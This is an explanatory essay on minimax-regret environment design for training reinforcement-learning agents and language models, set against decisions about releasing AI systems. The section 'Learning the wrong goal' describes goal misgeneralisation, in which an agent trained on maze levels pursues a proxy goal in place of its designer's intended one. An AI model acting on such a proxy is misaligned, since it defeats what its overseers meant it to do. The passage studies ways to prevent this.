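The maze reward explains why the levels start easy. An agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and one that fails earns nothing. Suppose the limit is 250 steps, and the antagonist solves one maze in 25 steps and another in 200, while the protagonist fails at both. The adversary earns 0.91 for the easy maze and only 0.28 for the hard one. It therefore earns most from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the two agents' rewards no longer differ much, and the adversary has to build a harder one.

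### What the equilibrium guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its largest regret over all possible levels if the three players are in a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist also cannot gain by changing their policies together. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player whose gains equal the protagonist's losses, so the standard theorem about two-player zero-sum games applies.

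The running example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose both agents withhold the system, and the adversary always makes it harmful. Either agent would lose by releasing it. The adversary gains nothing by making the system beneficial, because both agents would still withhold it and score the same. So nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and the estimated regret is zero. Yet withholding has a true regret of 60 if the system is beneficial, well above the 37.5 that a partial release achieves. This regret would show up in the estimate only if the adversary switched to a beneficial system and the antagonist switched to full release at the same time.

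Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. In their maze experiments, two variants that prevented the adversary and antagonist from coordinating also did worse than the original. The theorem does not establish that training will reach an equilibrium.

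Another of their theorems shows why minimax regret suits tasks where success is clearly defined. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, the gap between the two is larger than the spread within each, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret then selects a policy that does so, while maximising average return may not. In their example with five levels, one policy scores 75 on every level, which counts as a success. Each of five other policies scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, for an average of 80. Maximising the average therefore favours a policy that fails on one level, whereas minimax regret favours the policy that always scores 75, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

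No policy succeeds everywhere in the running example, because the developer must choose one share without knowing whether the system is beneficial or harmful. A maze agent, by contrast, can see the walls and behave differently in each maze.

### How well it worked in mazes

Dennis and colleagues trained agents in mazes of 13 by 13 tiles, where an agent could see only a 5 by 5 patch at a time. They then tested the agents on human-designed mazes they had never seen, with 10 attempts for each of five training runs. These are the success rates on the two hardest tests.

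| How the training levels were chosen | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
| To give the lowest return | 10% | 0% |
| To give the highest estimated regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED did much better than the alternatives, but its agents still failed most of the time, and the comparison used only five training runs. The choice of training levels mattered less on easier tests, which the agent could often complete by walking nearly straight to the goal.

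The results also depended on how the adversary built the mazes. In another version, the adversary chose what to put on each tile, one by one. Agents trained this way solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary mostly produced impossible mazes. Both agents score zero on an impossible maze, so the adversary would have had no gap between their scores to learn from.

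### The game on the running example

The theory can also be worked through by hand. Let the adversary make the system beneficial with probability p, while the chooser releases it to a share δ of users. The expected regret is

p × 60(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × 100δ = 60p + (100 − 160p)δ.

If p is below 0.625, the bracket is positive, so the chooser does best to withhold and has an expected regret of 60p. If p is above 0.625, the chooser releases fully and has an expected regret of 100(1 − p).

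| Probability that the adversary makes the system beneficial | Chooser's best reply | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withhold | 0 |
| 0.5 | Withhold | 30 |
| 0.625 | Any share | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | Release fully | 30 |
| 1 | Release fully | 0 |

The adversary does best at 0.625. The bracket is then zero, so every share gives the chooser an expected regret of 37.5. By releasing to 37.5 per cent of users, the chooser can keep its regret at exactly 37.5 whatever the adversary does. Neither side can improve on this, so 37.5 is both the value of the game and the minimax regret.

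Although indifference alone does not explain why the chooser should settle on 37.5 per cent, the adversary can exploit any other share. If the chooser released to half of users, the adversary could raise the regret to 50 by making the system harmful every time. Two learning algorithms may keep reacting to each other in this way for a long time. The chooser withholds, the adversary switches to beneficial systems, the chooser learns to release, and the adversary switches back to harmful ones. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the general difficulty that the agent's behaviour changes the levels while the levels change the agent's behaviour.

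The adversary picks 0.625 because it leaves the chooser worst off. This probability depends only on the payoffs, so it is not a forecast. If the possible harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the adversary would make the system beneficial with a probability of about 0.94, and a developer that treated this number as evidence would become more confident in the system because the possible harm was greater.

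Under the other ways of choosing levels, the chooser learns to withhold the system instead, which has a maximum regret of 60. Random levels would make the system beneficial half the time, and an adversary that minimised the chooser's return would always make it harmful.

### When training stagnates

Minimax regret can also stop an agent from learning things it could easily learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct end and -1 for choosing the wrong one. It can only guess, so its expected return is 0. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 1, and practice can't reduce it.

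Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns nothing, so regret is at most 0.9. At equilibrium, the adversary therefore builds only T-mazes, and the agent gets no practice in ordinary ones. An agent that solves every ordinary maze has the same maximum regret as one that solves none, so minimax regret ranks them equally.

Their remedy is to apply minimax regret repeatedly.

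1. Find the minimax-regret policy and the levels on which the adversary settles.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Find the minimax-regret policy for the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

The result is called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. Each repetition keeps the original limit on regret and does not increase the worst regret on the levels not yet used. Profiled regret similarly separates statistical decision rules that tie in the worst case.

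In one experiment, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When it could see which lever was correct, it earned 1 for pulling that lever and lost 1 for pulling any other. When it could not, it earned or lost 10, so a blind guess had a regret of about 19.7. Pulling the wrong lever when the answer was visible had a regret of only 2, so ordinary minimax regret provides no reason to use the visible answer. The standard method trained almost entirely on hidden answers and produced an agent that was effectively guessing even when it could see the answer. The refined method, ReMiDi, always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible and did as well as the standard method when it was hidden.

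Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to expose the problem, and they acknowledge that it has not been major in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on all the levels. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the adversary to settle on the hopeless levels, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. The refinement requires the algorithm to know which situations can arise on which levels, and in practice the algorithm stops after a few repetitions.

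A developer's plan can have the same weakness. Suppose a developer releases a system to 37.5 per cent of users because it can't tell whether the system is beneficial. In a third possible state, a burst of intrusions in the first week reveals a specific kind of misuse, and restricting access at once would avoid a loss of 30. In that state, a plan that leaves access unchanged has a regret of 30, and one that restricts it has none. Both plans have a largest regret of 37.5 across all the states, so they are equally good under minimax regret. The refinement would keep the initial share and then select the plan that restricts access after the intrusions.

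### Learning the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even in a highly capable agent, the agent learns a proxy goal that earns as much reward as its designer's intended goal in nearly all of its training. It then pursues the proxy when the two goals call for different actions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether regret-based training makes this less likely.

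One of their environments is a maze in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does just as well as one that looks for the cheese. Their rewards can differ only in levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and one training level in 1,000 has the cheese outside the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.001 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop before the mouse learns to look for the cheese. An adversary that selects levels for high regret would keep putting the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learned to look for it.

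Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this reasoning. Training on average return can produce an agent that pursues the proxy if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates. If training brings the agent's largest regret to within that error of the minimum, the agent's average return on any mix of the available levels is within that error of the best possible. The second result assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, which makes a regret of zero possible. If it can't, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no policy can avoid, which would be 37.5 in the running example.

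They then trained agents in three environments, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share needed with random levels | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares |
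| Keys that open chests | Collect keys, even useless ones | About 10% | Depended heavily on the estimate of regret |

One regret-based method stores high-regret levels and replays them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels. Neither used PAIRED's antagonist. The researchers tried each method with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate compares the agent's current return with the highest return seen so far on the level. The other uses the exact best possible return, which can be calculated only because the environments are simple.

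ACCEL with exact regret resisted goal misgeneralisation in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But with the practical estimate of regret, it did worse than training on random levels in the environment with keys and chests. High returns on that environment's distinguishing levels are hard to achieve by luck, so the algorithm underestimated the highest achievable return and the adversary concentrated on the wrong levels.

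The method also fails if the adversary never encounters a distinguishing level. When the training set contained none, ACCEL prevented the problem only if its random changes could create one, for example by moving the cheese. The researchers also assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels. If the designer mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, more practice would reinforce the error. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the broader point that when a training environment is compatible with two goals, the agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

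### Estimating regret

Most of these failures come from not knowing the best possible return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls the misestimation of regret "a fundamental challenge" for environment design, and much of the work in 2026 is aimed at reducing or avoiding it.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) criticise the two most common estimates of regret. Positive value loss measures how much better the agent did than it had predicted, which makes it poorly suited to finding levels where the agent does badly. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's predicted return from the best return it has achieved on the level. If the agent has never solved a maze and predicts failure, both estimates are zero, even if the maze has a solution worth 1.

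Their own estimate compares how promising an attempt looked at its best point with how it then turned out. They also build the maze piece by piece as the agent explores, so the adversary gets more precise feedback on what it has built. In mazes where the agent sometimes had to fetch a key to open a door, this combination beat the existing methods, and its lead grew as the training mazes went from 13 to 21 tiles across. Training took about four times as long. The method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, which avoids rewarding impossible levels but can also make it miss levels that are difficult but possible.

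Some researchers have stopped using regret to score levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. A common score for this is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites evidence that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare, which is one reason to use success rates instead. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters. These measures may well give the agent better practice, but they don't guarantee a limit on its largest regret. Mead and colleagues found that success rates did poorly in the mazes with keys.

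*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) measures a driving system's regret against a fixed reference system rather than the best possible one. This is easy to compute because both systems can drive the same route. But if the reference system is poor, a driving system can have zero regret and still perform far below the best possible level.

The largest application so far is to language models. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has one model play both roles. The model writes a small game as a computer program, along with a hint, then plays the game with and without the hint. The difference in average score is the estimate of regret. In one game, the model scored 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, for an estimate of 0.35. The estimate is low for games the model cannot win even with the hint and for games it can win without the hint.

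For a model with 30 billion parameters, the average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The best fixed set of training environments raised it to 53.0. It is hard to say how much of the gain is due to regret, because estimated regret had a weight of only 40 per cent in the reward for writing games, and the other 60 per cent depended on whether the model won about half the time. True regret is never negative, but the estimates for two smaller models were negative for long stretches, and both models still improved by more than five points. Liu and colleagues say they have not proved that their method gives the best possible training.

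Regret-based training has therefore worked well in small simulated worlds and shown promise in language models. Its guarantee applies to an idealised version in which regret is calculated exactly and the game reaches equilibrium, and nobody has achieved that in a complex environment.

### How far the parallel with policy goes

Parts of this method have close counterparts in the analysis of a release decision.

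| In training | In a release decision |
|---|---|
| A level | A state of the world |
| The adversary | Analysts searching for futures where a policy fails |
| The antagonist | An estimate of the best policy in each state |
| A level with regret that no policy can remove | A catastrophe scenario that dominates the analysis |
| The features that the adversary may vary | The range of futures that analysts consider |

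Researchers and policy analysts can make similar mistakes. In *PROWL* (2026), an adversary looks for situations where a model of a simulated world makes bad predictions. When the adversary had too much freedom, it found large errors mainly by moving the camera erratically, and training the model on those cases helped little elsewhere. Scenario discovery can go wrong in the same way if a policy fails in some futures only because of a quirk in the simulation. Keeping the adversary realistic helps, but someone has to decide what counts as realistic, just as the developer's advisers had to decide whether to include hidden harm.

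Dennis and colleagues also prove that environment design and choice without probabilities are almost the same problem. Nearly any sensible ranking of policies is equivalent to ranking them by average return, provided each policy may have its own mix of levels. In the running example, a 37.5 per cent release has a value of +4.5 if the system is assumed to be beneficial with probability 0.7, and full release has a value of −20 if that probability is assumed to be 0.5. Withholding is worth 0 either way, so the ranking matches minimax regret. But whether the system is beneficial does not depend on how many people receive it. The theorem shows that such a ranking can be written in this form, but it does not give a developer any reason to accept the ranking.

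The parallel fails in several ways that matter for policy. Most obviously, training relies on many attempts in which failure does little harm. In SPADE, the model played each game 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it, and losing wasted only computing time. A developer can release a system in stages but cannot repeat the release 80 times from the same starting point.

Training also has a known reward. The maze's designers set the reward for reaching the goal at up to 1, and nobody is harmed if they chose badly. The values in the running example are stipulated, but people would dispute the values in a real release.

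Estimating the optimum is also harder in policy than in reinforcement learning. An antagonist can prove that a maze has a solution by solving it, but nobody can show what the best release policy would have achieved in the same year. Even in a small grid of keys and chests, a poor estimate of the optimum made regret-based training worse than random practice. A policy analyst who has to guess the best outcome in every state should expect errors at least as serious.

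The maze results are evidence that minimax regret is useful for choosing training levels, but a policymaker needs evidence that it is useful for choosing deployment policies. Dennis and colleagues used it to choose practice mazes, then tested whether the agents could solve new ones. If random mazes had worked better, they could have switched to those. A developer that uses minimax regret to decide what share of users receives a system has no comparable test of the rule. The developer also faces no adversary that sets the state of the world to maximise its regret, though attackers and rival companies do respond to what it releases.

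### What a regret-trained agent shows about its own release

Suppose a developer uses this method to train an agent that finds software flaws, and the agent's regret is close to zero on every simulated network. This would be good evidence that the agent finds flaws about as well as possible on such networks. It would not show whether the developer should release the agent, because regret in training compares ways of searching for flaws, while regret in deployment compares releasing the agent with withholding it. An agent that finds every flaw would have no regret in training but could be extremely useful to defenders or attackers.

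Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, identify a related problem with judging an agent by its distance from the best possible result. An agent that improves on having no agent can fall as far short of the best result as one that does harm. In the running example, a 37.5 per cent release has a regret of 37.5 in each state, but it gains 22.5 in one and loses 37.5 in the other.

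They propose comparing an agent with two other reference points. The baseline value is what would happen without the agent, which corresponds to withholding it. The orthogonal value is roughly that of a world arranged without regard to what people want. In their small grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowered the result to 3.9 would have undone half of what people had built up. A developer could report such a figure alongside regret, but would still need to estimate what would happen without the agent.

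Regret-based training could still make a release safer in one respect. An agent that has practised on the rare levels where its intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour is less likely to pursue the proxy after release. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this protection could improve over time, because more capable AI systems should be better at finding such levels. They also warn that training an agent to be more capable without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.

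The guarantee covers any mix of levels the adversary can build, but no other levels. If the owners of every simulated network repair a flaw within a week, no adversary can build a situation like the PHP case, in which many systems may never get the fix. The developer would have to add that possibility to the simulation. It would also have to decide what the agent should do in such a network, such as whether to report a flaw that few owners will ever repair, because a reward for finding flaws does not settle that.
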